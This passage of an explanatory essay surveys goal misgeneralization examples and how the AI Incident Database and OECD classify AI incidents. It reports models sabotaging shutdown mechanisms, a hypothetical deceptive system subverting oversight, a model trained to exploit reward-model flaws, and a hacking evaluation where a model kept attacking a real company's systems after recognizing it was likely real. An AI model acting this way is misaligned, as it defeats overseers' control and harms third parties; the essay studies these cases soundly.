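One reader rejected most of the examples as failures of ability, arguing that an agent will of course fail if researchers suddenly change its surroundings and give it no chance to adapt. The tree agent, which could adapt, eventually succeeded. The authors hold that continued learning does not remove the problem, because whenever a system acts, everything before that moment counts as its training. If the trees could not grow back, the damage from a single bout of overcutting would be permanent. The objection is stronger for the sphere agent, which may never have learned what a run of negative rewards means because following the expert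 had always been enough. If so, it lacked an ability as well as the right goal, and Krakovna's second question has no clear answer.

### A1, A2 and systems nobody has built

Shah and colleagues present their five examples as demonstrations, but the examples matter to them mainly because of what could happen with far more capable systems. They present those future cases as hypotheticals, asking the reader to "consider" two possible systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The first, A1, does what its designers intend. The second, A2, pursues some undesired goal but, "by assumption", is smart enough to know that its designers will penalize it if it shows this.

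During training, A1 and A2 take the same action in every situation and receive the same reward. Training based only on behavior and rewards therefore provides no basis for selecting A1 over A2, even if every reward is correct. If training does produce A2, the authors expect it to try to subvert human oversight.

This argument shows that correct rewards do not rule out A2, but it doesn't show that A2 is likely. That depends on what else influences training, such as which of the two is easier to learn. The paper invites research on how often goal misgeneralization occurs in practice.

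CoinRun supports part of the argument. Its agent, too, could have learned either of two goals that earned the same reward in training, and it learned the unintended one. But its behavior revealed this the first time somebody moved the coin. The agent had no representation of human objections and no reason to hide its goal. A2 differs by concealing its goal, and none of the five examples is evidence for that. A catalog that listed A2 as a more advanced case of CoinRun would make the concealment seem better supported than it is.

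In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a longer argument of the same kind. They say that, without substantial effort to prevent it, AGI systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively for higher reward and could acquire internal goals that conflict with human interests. A leading machine learning conference published the paper after peer review, and Ngo and colleagues revised it as late as March 2025, but its claims about AGI are still forecasts. A column for the type of source would fix most of the older list's problems, but here it would label both this argument and the CoinRun experiment "research paper".

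### What the companion list asks for

Found cases, constructed cases and hypotheticals could most easily be confused in the public spreadsheet. Shah and colleagues invite contributions from anyone who has "come across goal misgeneralisation in AI research". Read literally, this excludes A2, which nobody has come across. The wording at least hints at a rule for admitting examples based on evidence, which the older list's "clear hack" test did not.

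The announcement doesn't describe the spreadsheet's columns, though, and it has no question about whether contributors found a case by chance or set out to produce it. It also doesn't explain how to handle a case like InstructGPT, where the behavior certainly occurred but it is unclear how to classify it. Shah and colleagues carefully separated demonstrations from hypotheticals in their own writing, but a one-line summary in a spreadsheet would lose that distinction unless a column recorded it.

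Two columns would matter more for this list than for the older one. One would show whether the case was found or constructed. The other would give the evidence for the goal, because a column headed "goal pursued" makes it easy for a compiler to record an interpretation as an observation.

### Observed behavior, inferred goal

The researchers observed that the agent ran to the end of the level. The claim that its goal was to go right is an explanation of that observation, and other explanations are possible. Langosco and colleagues considered whether the agent was instead heading for the wall that had always stood beside the coin. To test this, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but theirs went through and kept moving right all 114 times that it reached the wall.

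That result rules out the wall as an explanation of the agent's movements, but the wall did matter to the agent's reward estimates. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The actor behaved as if its goal were to go right, while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, so a single spreadsheet cell for "goal pursued" would have to leave one of these out.

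Alternatively, the agent may have had no goal, only a habit of pressing right and jumping when something was in the way. A level where the only route to the right-hand end first leads left would help distinguish these possibilities, because an agent with the goal should take the detour and one with only the habit should get stuck. Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments comes close to this test. They trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to the corner. The mazes varied and were full of detours, so a fixed habit would not have been enough.

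The researchers also gave a formal version of the distinction between goal and habit. Take a path τ that a system follows. It could come from an agent pursuing some goal *R*, or from what they call a device, a fixed rule *d* that turns each observation into an action. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over its possible goals or rules, with prior weights η:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over goals *R*

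*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over rules *d*

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns low reward in the new setting and the agent explanation, on average, gives its paths a higher probability than the device explanation does. The goals that fit best are those with the highest product of *p*(τ | *R*), the probability of path τ given goal *R*, and η(*R*), the prior probability of that goal.

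The researchers used a 20-by-20 grid to test their method, which estimates the probability that an agent produced a given path. The probability was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a familiar route. These answers were right, but the test was easy because the researchers had generated the paths with simple rules that imitated each kind of failure. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. For CoinRun, they say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible wrong goal exists.

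Gopher's redundant questions need the same scrutiny. The model may have acquired a goal of asking before answering, or it may have been copying the layout of its ten worked examples, which all contained questions followed by an answer. Language models are very good at continuing patterns. Adding an example without questions would not settle the matter, because the model might well stop asking under either explanation.

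A better test would change how the model gets information. The prompt could say that the values are now in a table, which the model can consult by naming a row, and then give an expression with no unknowns. A model that values gathering information should look up a row it doesn't need, while one that is copying the layout should either ask "What's 6?" as before or just answer. Until somebody runs a test like that, "asks at least one question" is the safer entry.

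Experiments on newer language models raise the same difficulty, with higher stakes. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a simple task and let them learn that their computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. The sabotage alone does not show that the models wanted to survive.

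Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already examined Palisade's early results that July. They suggested that the models resisted because they had been told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade's fuller study also found that the wording of the instructions mattered a great deal, but some models still interfered with the shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

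Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the behavior, though probably not all of it. The rest does not show a wish to survive, because a model that aims only to finish its task also has a reason to keep the computer running. Announcing the shutdown when no task remains would help to distinguish the two explanations.

A stronger inference is possible when researchers know the model's goal in advance. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It learned, for example, to put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong, because it had been trained on text stating that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It also exploited some flaws that the researchers had described to it but never trained it to exploit, as one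 would expect if it had learned a goal rather than a set of separate habits. Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to discover it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed.

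## The AI Incident Database: admitting only alleged events

Most of the failures on the two research lists happened in a simulator, a video game or a laboratory test and hurt nobody. The editors of the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, want cases that caused harm or nearly did. They take aviation as their model, and in *Defining an "AI Incident"* they credit shared archives of past accidents with much of the increasing safety of air travel.

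They also explain that experts have long disagreed about what artificial intelligence is, so they accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. Those rules determine what a reader can conclude from an entry's inclusion in the database.

### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. A report is a source document about it, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure, and one incident can have many reports. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a local newspaper reports this, the editors create an incident and attach the article. If a regulator then investigates, the editors attach its notice to the same incident, because both documents concern the same event.

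An issue is an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", so the category can include harms that have already happened without anyone noticing.

A variant is a further event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) can group variants under the first incident instead of giving each one its own number. According to a note on the database's incident pages, variants "do not need to have been reported outside the AIID", so the only evidence for a variant can be the submitter's own account.

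### The backlog behind the issue category

By late 2022 the database had more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, along with a queue of other reports that described no harm event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier, called "issues", to hold these other reports.

The main example was facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but the editors knew of no case in which it had misidentified a Palestinian. They could have counted the system's existence as a violation of privacy and of the right not to be discriminated against. But an incident has to be something that would not have happened without AI, and removing the system might not remove the harm that the checkpoint's human operators cause. Because the database had only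 one category, the editors had to either record a doubtful incident or leave the system out.

McGregor and colleagues borrowed their solution from computer security, where a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures distinguishes a known weakness in web server software from an event in which a server exposes private data. People who run servers shouldn't have to see a leak before they fix the weakness. Recording an issue likewise lets people know that an incident is likely unless somebody acts. McGregor and colleagues also expected that some governments might penalize companies for failing to disclose AI incidents. With a lower tier, a company could disclose a problem first and argue about its classification later.

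Variants dealt with the separate problem of volume. If the checkpoint system misidentified a thousand people, a thousand separate incidents would overwhelm the editors.

### Five questions for a candidate incident

Version 2 of the editorial guide, which Atherton and McGregor released on October 1, 2026, turns the definition of an incident into five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editors identify an AI system, even if they don't know the exact model?
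3. Did the AI system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

The third question editors ask is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Suppose a company gathers data about its employees for an AI program, and ordinary faults in access control expose the data. The leak is outside the database's scope because AI had nothing to do with it.

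The fourth question can separate cases in which the model produced the same text. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot for precedents and receive an invented one. Atherton and McGregor normally treat the false citation as a product error or an issue if someone catches it in a private draft, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files it in court, because a judge and the other parties have to deal with it. The number of such incidents therefore depends on how often lawyers fail to check their drafts as well as on how often models invent cases.

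In a near harm, a chain of events could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system stopped it. An event counts if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A scam with a cloned voice also counts if a bank employee steps in just before the victim sends the money.

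This boundary is less clear than the robot examples suggest, because the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and the way an organization works. A passer-by who pulls the plug is clearly outside the system, but a worker assigned to the emergency switch may be part of it, and then cutting the power looks like a safeguard working as designed. A company could perhaps stop its near harms from counting as such by hiring someone to watch the robot. The factory would be safer, but the database would contain less information about how the robot behaves.

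A paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack fails the first question, so it is an issue. The issue can lead to an incident once attackers use the weakness against a real target. A failed attack may still count as a near harm if the harm was credible and something independent prevented it.

The fifth question, whether at least one source supports the essential event, is fairly lenient. Atherton and McGregor prefer an official document or a company's disclosure, then independent reporting, but they accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. The invented airline passenger might therefore get an incident number based on one post, while the university team that tested the same assistant presumably would not, although its evidence is much better. This is because the editors select for consequences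 in the world and require only enough evidence to support an allegation.

### What the exclusions remove

Atherton and McGregor also list kinds of material that editors should presume are not incidents. The ones that matter most for a comparison with the research lists are:

- thought experiments, forecasts and speculative scenarios without an event
- benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that stay inside testing or private drafting
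- proof-of-concept security demonstrations that lead to no harm or credible near harm outside the demonstration.

Routine downtime is also out, even if thousands of users complain, unless it has a serious effect such as interrupting emergency care.

These exclusions remove most of what the research lists contain. The flipped Lego block, the networks that learned to alternate between foods and the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin all occurred only in research. The deceptive system A2 is a thought experiment. InstructGPT had users, but its advice on robbing a grocery store would count only if it had some harmful consequence. The Roomba ran in somebody's home, but its bumping into furniture backwards is probably what Atherton and McGregor call "ordinary friction".

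The exclusions are presumptions, however, and a test can produce an incident if it has effects outside the test. In *Incident 1627* (2026), Anthropic and a company called Irregular were testing how well Claude Opus 4.7 could hack a fictional target that had the same domain name as a real company. The model reached the real company's systems, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In four runs, it continued attacking after recognizing that the target was probably real.

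This was both an evaluation and a real intrusion, so neither "laboratory" nor "real world" would be a good label for it on its own. The database's rule handles the case well because the criterion is whether the failure stayed inside the test. If the model had broken into only the fictional company, it would have shown much the same skill, but the database would not have assigned an incident number.

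### "Alleged" is part of the definition

Atherton and McGregor write that the database records public allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", so an event can be admitted without anyone having verified it. An incident's title is an editor's summary of what the sources support, not a finding about legal liability or technical cause.

Paeth and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty would remain even if the law forced companies to report. Logs may be missing or destroyed, and nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. They conclude that editors should work with the uncertainty, as investigators do in aviation and cybersecurity. They also acknowledged in 2024 that the database's core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty and left that task to the classifications that other groups add to the records.

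Version 2 of the guide goes some way toward filling this gap by matching the wording of titles to the state of the evidence:

| What the sources provide | Wording for the title |
|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| An admission by the company or institution | State the admitted event directly, but stay cautious about any disputed cause or harm |
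| A formal finding by a court or regulator | State the finding directly and name the body if that helps |
| A settlement without an admission | Continue to describe the wrongdoing as alleged |
| A dispute over whether something is authentic or AI-generated | Attribute the judgment to whoever made it |

The row on settlements helps readers avoid the common mistake of treating a settlement as proof of the claim. A company may settle a lawsuit because paying costs less than a trial.

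One title on the AI Incident Database's *Claude* page is "Anthropic Allegedly Copied Copyrighted Song Lyrics Without Permission to Train Claude". Music publishers made that claim in a lawsuit, and Anthropic denies infringement. The title of *Incident 1479* states as fact that a Florida woman's false police reports used a ChatGPT-generated image of a man who did not exist. She admitted her guilt and a court convicted her. The editors' note on the Japanese version of the record dates the judgment to December 2025, five months before they added the incident to the database, so they had good reason to leave out "allegedly".

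Another title on the *Claude* page begins "Anthropic Said DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax Used Fraudulent Accounts". Naming the accuser is better than using an adverb because readers can take into account that Anthropic is accusing its competitors.

Later reporting sometimes discredits an earlier claim. A forensic report may turn out to be a forgery, or experts may dispute that a video was a deepfake. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop adding such a case, or to revise an existing record to show the doubt. If nobody can support the claim that AI was involved, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. Incident records are therefore provisional, and anyone who cites one should give the date they read it.

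### From a court filing to a title

On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. On April 18 the firm apologized to the judge in a letter for inaccurate citations and other errors, as Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. The errors listed in the letter included AI "hallucinations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The database's editors recorded the case as *Incident 1558*, with articles about the letter from Reuters, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* as its three reports.

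The case easily passes the five questions. The filing is a specific event. The firm said that AI had produced some of the errors, so AI's role is not a guess. The filing harmed the court and the other parties, including the opposing lawyers, who had found the problems. The evidence includes the firm's own admission, which was against its interest.

The editors dated the incident April 9, when the motion reached the court, rather than April 18 or the day of the news stories. The sources did not identify the tool, so the editors entered the general class "Generative AI developers" in the developer field instead of naming a developer such as OpenAI.

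The title was "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". "Reportedly" is too weak here because the firm had admitted the errors, and under the rule for admissions the title should state them directly. The October guide uses this case as a model, and its version of the title states, without "Reportedly", that the motion "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors". The live title was written before that guide and still included "Reportedly" in August 2026.

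*Incident 1627* has the same problem. Its title included the word "Reportedly" in November 2026, a month after the new guide came out, although Anthropic itself had disclosed the break-in. A reader who takes the word as a grade of the evidence would give a company's own disclosure the same weight as an anonymous complaint.

### What the issue category mixes together

With possible harms moved elsewhere, the incident collection has a fairly clear meaning, but the issue category is harder to interpret. In announcing it, McGregor and colleagues gave three headlines that did not qualify as incidents. The headline about altered street signs reports an experimental result. Another said that AI and deepfakes present new risks for internet relationships, but the editors objected that the risks lacked a specific example. The third was about a Chinese AI "prosecutor", whose "inevitable harm event has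 not happened yet". The word "inevitable" makes this description a confident forecast.

The change of definition also applied to existing records. The AI Incident Database (2022) published a list of six incidents that its editors had converted to issues:

| Former incident | What the sources described | Why the editors moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 21: Winograd Schema Challenge | A contest in understanding ambiguous sentences, with poor results | A weakness, not a harm event |
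| 62: AI-written Christmas carols | A neural network trained on 240 carols | It was meant to be funny, and was |
| 85: GPT-3 article in *The Guardian* | A published op-ed with threats to humankind | Unclear whether it harmed anyone |
| 159: Tesla Autopilot | Security researchers' attacks on lane recognition | Harms only projected |
| 287: GPT-3 as a medical assistant | A company's trial, in which the model told a mock patient to kill themselves | Not in real use for these tasks |
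| 298: Facial recognition app at Harvard | A student's working app and worries about its misuse | Harms predicted, but not yet seen |

In the terms used for the other catalogs, numbers 21, 159 and 287 are experiments or close to it. Number 298 combines a real product with a prediction. Number 85 was a real event, but nobody could identify a victim. Number 62 is a joke that describes no risk, so it is unclear why it became an issue.

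Version 2 leaves the "issue" category just as wide. Atherton and McGregor classify vulnerability reports as issues, along with a general claim that generative AI could be used for propaganda. They also say that if a study finds a statistical disparity but identifies no particular events, editors should treat it as an issue until they can find the cases behind it. Suppose researchers showed from a company's records that its hiring software had turned down women more often than equally qualified men, without identifying any one decision. Their study would have the same label as a columnist's worry about deepfakes, even though it would be much better evidence of harm than many single complaints.

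The label "issue" covers experiments, speculation and measured patterns of real harm without distinguishing between them. The category still serves its original purpose of letting the editors keep material they would otherwise have to discard, and readers can still open the source. But anyone who counts all issues as "demonstrated risks" or as "mere predictions" will misclassify many of them. An extra field could separate weaknesses shown in tests, systems in use with no known victim, statistical patterns and predictions.

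### Early records that today's rules would not admit

The editors moved six cases in the 2022 cleanup but missed at least one obvious one, the boat race. It is still *Incident 65*, and its only report is OpenAI's own post about the experiment. The incident form requires a harmed party, so the record lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the victim. Under the present guide, the case would presumably be an issue at most.

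*Incident 29* is odder, because it is the tank story. It is described as "potentially apocryphal", yet the record lists the United States government as having allegedly built the classifier, used it and suffered the harm. The incident is dated to September 2011, decades after the supposed events. In 2022 the editors named it as a candidate for removal because it might be apocryphal, but it remains in the incident collection.

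The record has three reports, but none is a report of the event itself. The first is Gwern Branwen's essay disputing the story. The second is about a simulated space mission, and seems to be the story of the planning program that killed off most of its crew. The third is the editors' own list of downgraded incidents. Newer records have reports about the right case, but the number of reports can still overstate the corroboration. *Incident 1627* has 16 reports, which include many news stories about a single announcement by Anthropic, plus two documents from Anthropic itself.

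The title of *Incident 29*, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", doesn't include "allegedly" or "reportedly". A plain title in an older record therefore doesn't indicate strong evidence.

Readers can also easily mistake downgraded records for current incidents. *Incident 21* keeps its number and page, though its title now ends with "(migrated to Issue)". In 2026 the page for the boat race still listed the attack on Tesla's lane recognition as a "similar incident", without a migration note.

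Atherton and McGregor want large cleanups of old records to be planned projects with a log of the changes. This is sensible, because unlogged edits would make the collection hard to cite, but it means that the oldest records need the most care. Of the nine records made up of the boat race, the six downgraded records and the two that the editors marked as candidates, six have numbers below 100.

### The OECD puts the line at harm

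The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has its own terms, "AI incident" and "AI hazard". Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* summarizes the distinction as one between actual and potential harm.

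The terms look like equivalents of "incident" and "issue", but they divide the cases in a different place. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The table applies their definitions to four of Atherton and McGregor's examples:

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer files a false AI citation in court | Incident | Incident, if it caused one of the listed harms |
| Worker cuts power to a dangerous robot | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard |
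| Robot detects its own fault and stops | Usually not an incident | Probably a hazard |
| Paper shows a theoretical attack | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

The OECD's distinction is easier to apply to the robot cases, because nobody has to decide whether the worker was part of the system. Neither case involved harm, so both are hazards. But a hazard can be an event that has already happened or one that may never happen. Perset and Aranda include "AI-related risks" among hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents. The OECD's "hazard" is therefore even less informative than the database's "issue" for a reader who wants to know what has occurred.

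The other difference is that the OECD's definition of an incident does not contain the word "alleged". Taken literally, this definition is stricter, because it includes an event only if the AI system actually led to the harm. But the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects and classifies cases automatically from the news, so in practice its incidents also depend on what journalists have reported.

Some of the same people worked on both sets of definitions. Kevin Paeth did early research and drafting for the OECD paper, and Sean McGregor gave feedback on it. Paeth and colleagues later announced that they would harmonize the database's issues with the OECD's hazards, and predicted that "hazard" would become the usual term. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue". If the editors adopted the OECD's terms in full, every near harm would leave the incident collection, lowering the total without any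 change in actual events.

### Coverage, counts and current totals

An event can enter the database only if someone reports it publicly and an editor finds the report. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language news to be overrepresented. Harms inside private organizations, harms to marginalized groups and harms that look like ordinary administration are likely to be missing. For example, a benefits office that wrongly turns people away is unlikely to make the news. A lack of records for a country or an industry is therefore not evidence that nothing went wrong there.

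Incident counts for a single company can also mislead. A company may have many incidents because it sells many products, or because editors once applied its name too freely. When editors merge two entries for the same company, its count can rise suddenly. A product may also change almost completely while keeping its brand name, so a record from 2022 may describe a quite different system from the one on sale in 2026.

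Incidents vary widely in size, but each adds one to the total. One record concerns at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm or sexualized content about minors. *Incident 1479* concerns one image and one woman's false reports to the police. On a single day in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during its evaluations, and the editors recorded them as three incidents. They dated all three July 30 because Anthropic had not said when each one happened, although such events went back as far as April. A chart of incidents by month would therefore show a cluster in July that reflects the date of the announcement.

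The editors' chart showed slightly more than 400 incidents in December 2022. Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 in 2024, with over 3,000 reports. By late November 2026, incident numbers on the database's *Claude* page went up to 1740, and report 7672 already had a page in August. These serial numbers run higher than the true totals because *Incident 21* still has its number although it is no longer an incident, and report 2471 is the editors' list of downgrades. The database probably had about 1,700 incidents in late 2026.

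On these figures, the database grew by roughly 18 incidents a month up to the summer of 2024 and about twice that since. The increase could come from more harm, wider use of AI, more press attention or more hours of editing, and the totals cannot separate these causes. Some new records also describe old events. The OECD faced a similar problem in May 2026, when its monitor held about 14,731 incidents and hazards. AI incidents seemed to be getting more media attention, but their share of all AI news had fallen.

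Atherton and McGregor also warn against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure. Aviation measures exposure by the miles passengers fly, and the 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970 that the database's editors hold up as a model takes those miles into account.

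## Classifications added to incident records: harm caused, cause known, cause suspected

Each record in the AI Incident Database describes an alleged event, and often only the wording of its title shows how well established that event is. Outside teams have labeled many of the records, and some of their labels are more precise about the evidence than the record itself. The editors call each set of labels a taxonomy. They include only taxonomies that meet a certain standard of quality, but the contributors are responsible for the content, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*.

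The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University labels incidents by whether harm occurred. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy has labels for the technical cause and for how sure the annotator is of it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the reports and score the severity of the harm.

### Three ways to run a red light

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, imagine a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, CSET classifies the incident as a harm event, because harm definitely occurred. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, the incident is a near miss. If the intersection is empty, it is a harm issue, because nobody was in danger but the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later.

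The car makes the same mistake in all three cases, so a description of its behavior alone would not distinguish them. CSET's glossary treats near misses as a subset of issues, but the database counts near harms as incidents. For example, Incident 8 in the database is a self-driving Uber that ran a red light in 2016 and nearly hit another car.

CSET applies these three levels only to tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property, which a third party can verify. Its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, such as discrimination or the spread of misinformation. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that it distressed the fans or the referee. Hoffmann and Frase decided not to separate actual from possible intangible harm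 because the line is less clear and the reports often lack enough detail.

CSET also requires a direct link between the harm and the behavior of an AI system. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as Incident 31, but Hoffmann and Frase do not count it as AI harm. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 annotated incidents in information and communication met CSET's definition, compared with 6 of the 15 in education.

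### Forty-four unclear cases

The first edition of CSET's taxonomy, created in 2021, had a simpler question: "Was harm caused, or was it a near miss?" The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the answers for 100 incidents:

| Answer | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Harm caused | 41 |
| Near miss | 15 |
| Unclear or unknown | 44 |

The annotators' most common answer was that they could not tell whether an incident involved harm. Between 41 and 85 of the incidents did, depending on how many of the unclear cases are counted. Describing these records as "100 cases of AI harm" therefore overstates the total by 15 to 59.

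CSET doesn't explain on its page why so many cases were unclear, and an "unclear" label is not evidence that nobody was hurt. Some reports may have had too little detail. In other cases, the annotators may have known what happened but not whether it counted as harm, as with the referee. Some records may not have described a harm event at all, because CSET began this work before the editors created the separate category for issues in late 2022.

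The severity grades in the first edition are easy to misread because they cover both harm that happened and harm that nearly happened. "Severe" includes cases in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a fatal crash and a near miss can get the same grade. Readers have to check a separate field to learn whether harm occurred. The annotators marked severity as unclear for only 16 incidents, so at least 27 of the 44 incidents with unclear harm still have a severity grade.

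The grades also contain at least one apparent inconsistency. Eight incidents are marked as having caused deaths, but at most seven can have either of the two grades whose definitions include deaths.

The 41% figure can't be applied to the whole database, which has grown to about 1,700 incidents. CSET later annotated a larger set with the second edition of its taxonomy, but *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) explains that even this set was not a random sample.

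### Was it only a test?

In the second edition, annotators answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to four questions about whether the event was a test or demonstration. The questions distinguish tests by developers, producers or researchers from tests by users, and controlled conditions from operational ones. A controlled test might take place on an isolated computer or a closed track for self-driving cars, while operational conditions are close to ordinary use. Annotators also record whether the system had been deployed or sold to users.

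CSET asks these questions to help judge whether harm was likely. A test in controlled conditions exposes fewer people to danger, and a test by users is riskier because they may not know the system well. The answers also show the setting of the event, which the database's division into incidents and issues does not. For example, a "yes" to the question about developers' tests in controlled conditions would distinguish OpenAI's boat race from a crash on a public road.

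The instructions for these questions need some correction. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, the question about developers' tests in operational conditions tells annotators to answer both "yes" and "no" if the conditions were controlled. This looks like a copying error, but it could have affected the answers. Some events, such as Claude's break-in at a real company during a hacking evaluation, would be hard to classify even with correct instructions.

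The instructions on discrimination are stricter than the database's admission rule, which accepts an allegation. Annotators may mark that discrimination occurred only with clear evidence. They must mark conflicting accounts as unsure and may not infer discrimination "based on expectation alone".

Two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task. They counted 214 incidents with CSET's labels in 2024. In October 2025, Hoffmann still gave the number as "more than 200", although the database had passed 1,200 incidents.

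### How sure is the annotator about the cause?

News stories about AI failures usually explain what the system was for, but rarely what went wrong inside it. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, presents a taxonomy designed for this situation, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). Annotators label the system's goal, its methods and technologies, and the technical causes of its failure, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known label almost certainly applies and a potential label probably does.

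Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method on Incident 72. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, because Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". The annotation proceeds in four steps:

1. The reports make it clear that the software was translating, so the goal is "Translation".
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. One is about gender bias in Google Translate, and another is about a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
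3. One article mentions that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation that August. This supports the label "Neural Network" for the technology.
4. None of the quoted passages explains the error itself. One notes that Arabic is hard to translate because it has so many dialects, and specialists know that translation systems do worse on languages with little training data. With the similar incidents, this leads to the labels "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias", meaning roughly that the training data were skewed.

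The published diagram of this example leaves out the modifiers. By the definitions, "Translation" should be marked "known", and "Neural Network" probably should be too. It would be safer to mark the two causes "potential", because they are inferred from general knowledge and other cases, and an ordinary programming error could also have produced the mistranslation.

"Known" describes the annotator's confidence, and a cause can be marked known even if nobody investigated the system. This would be a serious weakness if GMF did not also have fields for the passages that support each label and for the annotator's reasoning. When these are filled in, a reader can tell whether a known cause rests on a company's statement or on an expert's judgment based on a newspaper article.

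The counts on the GMF page suggest that annotators use the modifiers roughly as intended:

| Label | Known | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: Autonomous Driving | 37 | 0 |
| Technology: Convolutional Neural Network | 47 | 39 |
| Cause: Generalization Failure | 68 | 24 |
| Cause: Distributional Bias | 39 | 25 |

Only three incidents have a goal marked as potential, so annotators are nearly always sure what a system was for. They are much less sure how it worked and why it failed. They were nearly certain that distributional bias was a cause in only 39 incidents, but a reader who ignored the modifiers could report up to 64.

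In an early trial on 41 incidents, annotators marked 51% of all labels as "potential". They assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, so a chart that counts cause labels will total far more than the number of incidents.

In the method's second step, earlier annotations help determine later ones, so a guess can spread. If one annotator suspects that limited training data caused a translation failure, the next annotator who looks up translation failures will find that label and may repeat it. After a few rounds, five incidents could seem to confirm what began as one person's suspicion. The "potential" modifier guards against this only if later annotators notice it and keep it unless they have new evidence.

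GMF covers a minority of the database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 annotated incidents out of more than 750, or about a quarter. In July 2026, the GMF page gave counts only for the most common labels, so the current total is uncertain. If nobody had added annotations since 2024, the share would have fallen to about 11%. Not every incident needs a GMF annotation, because some involve no technical failure. A deepfake program used for fraud, for example, may work exactly as its developer intended.

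### A language model sorts the reports

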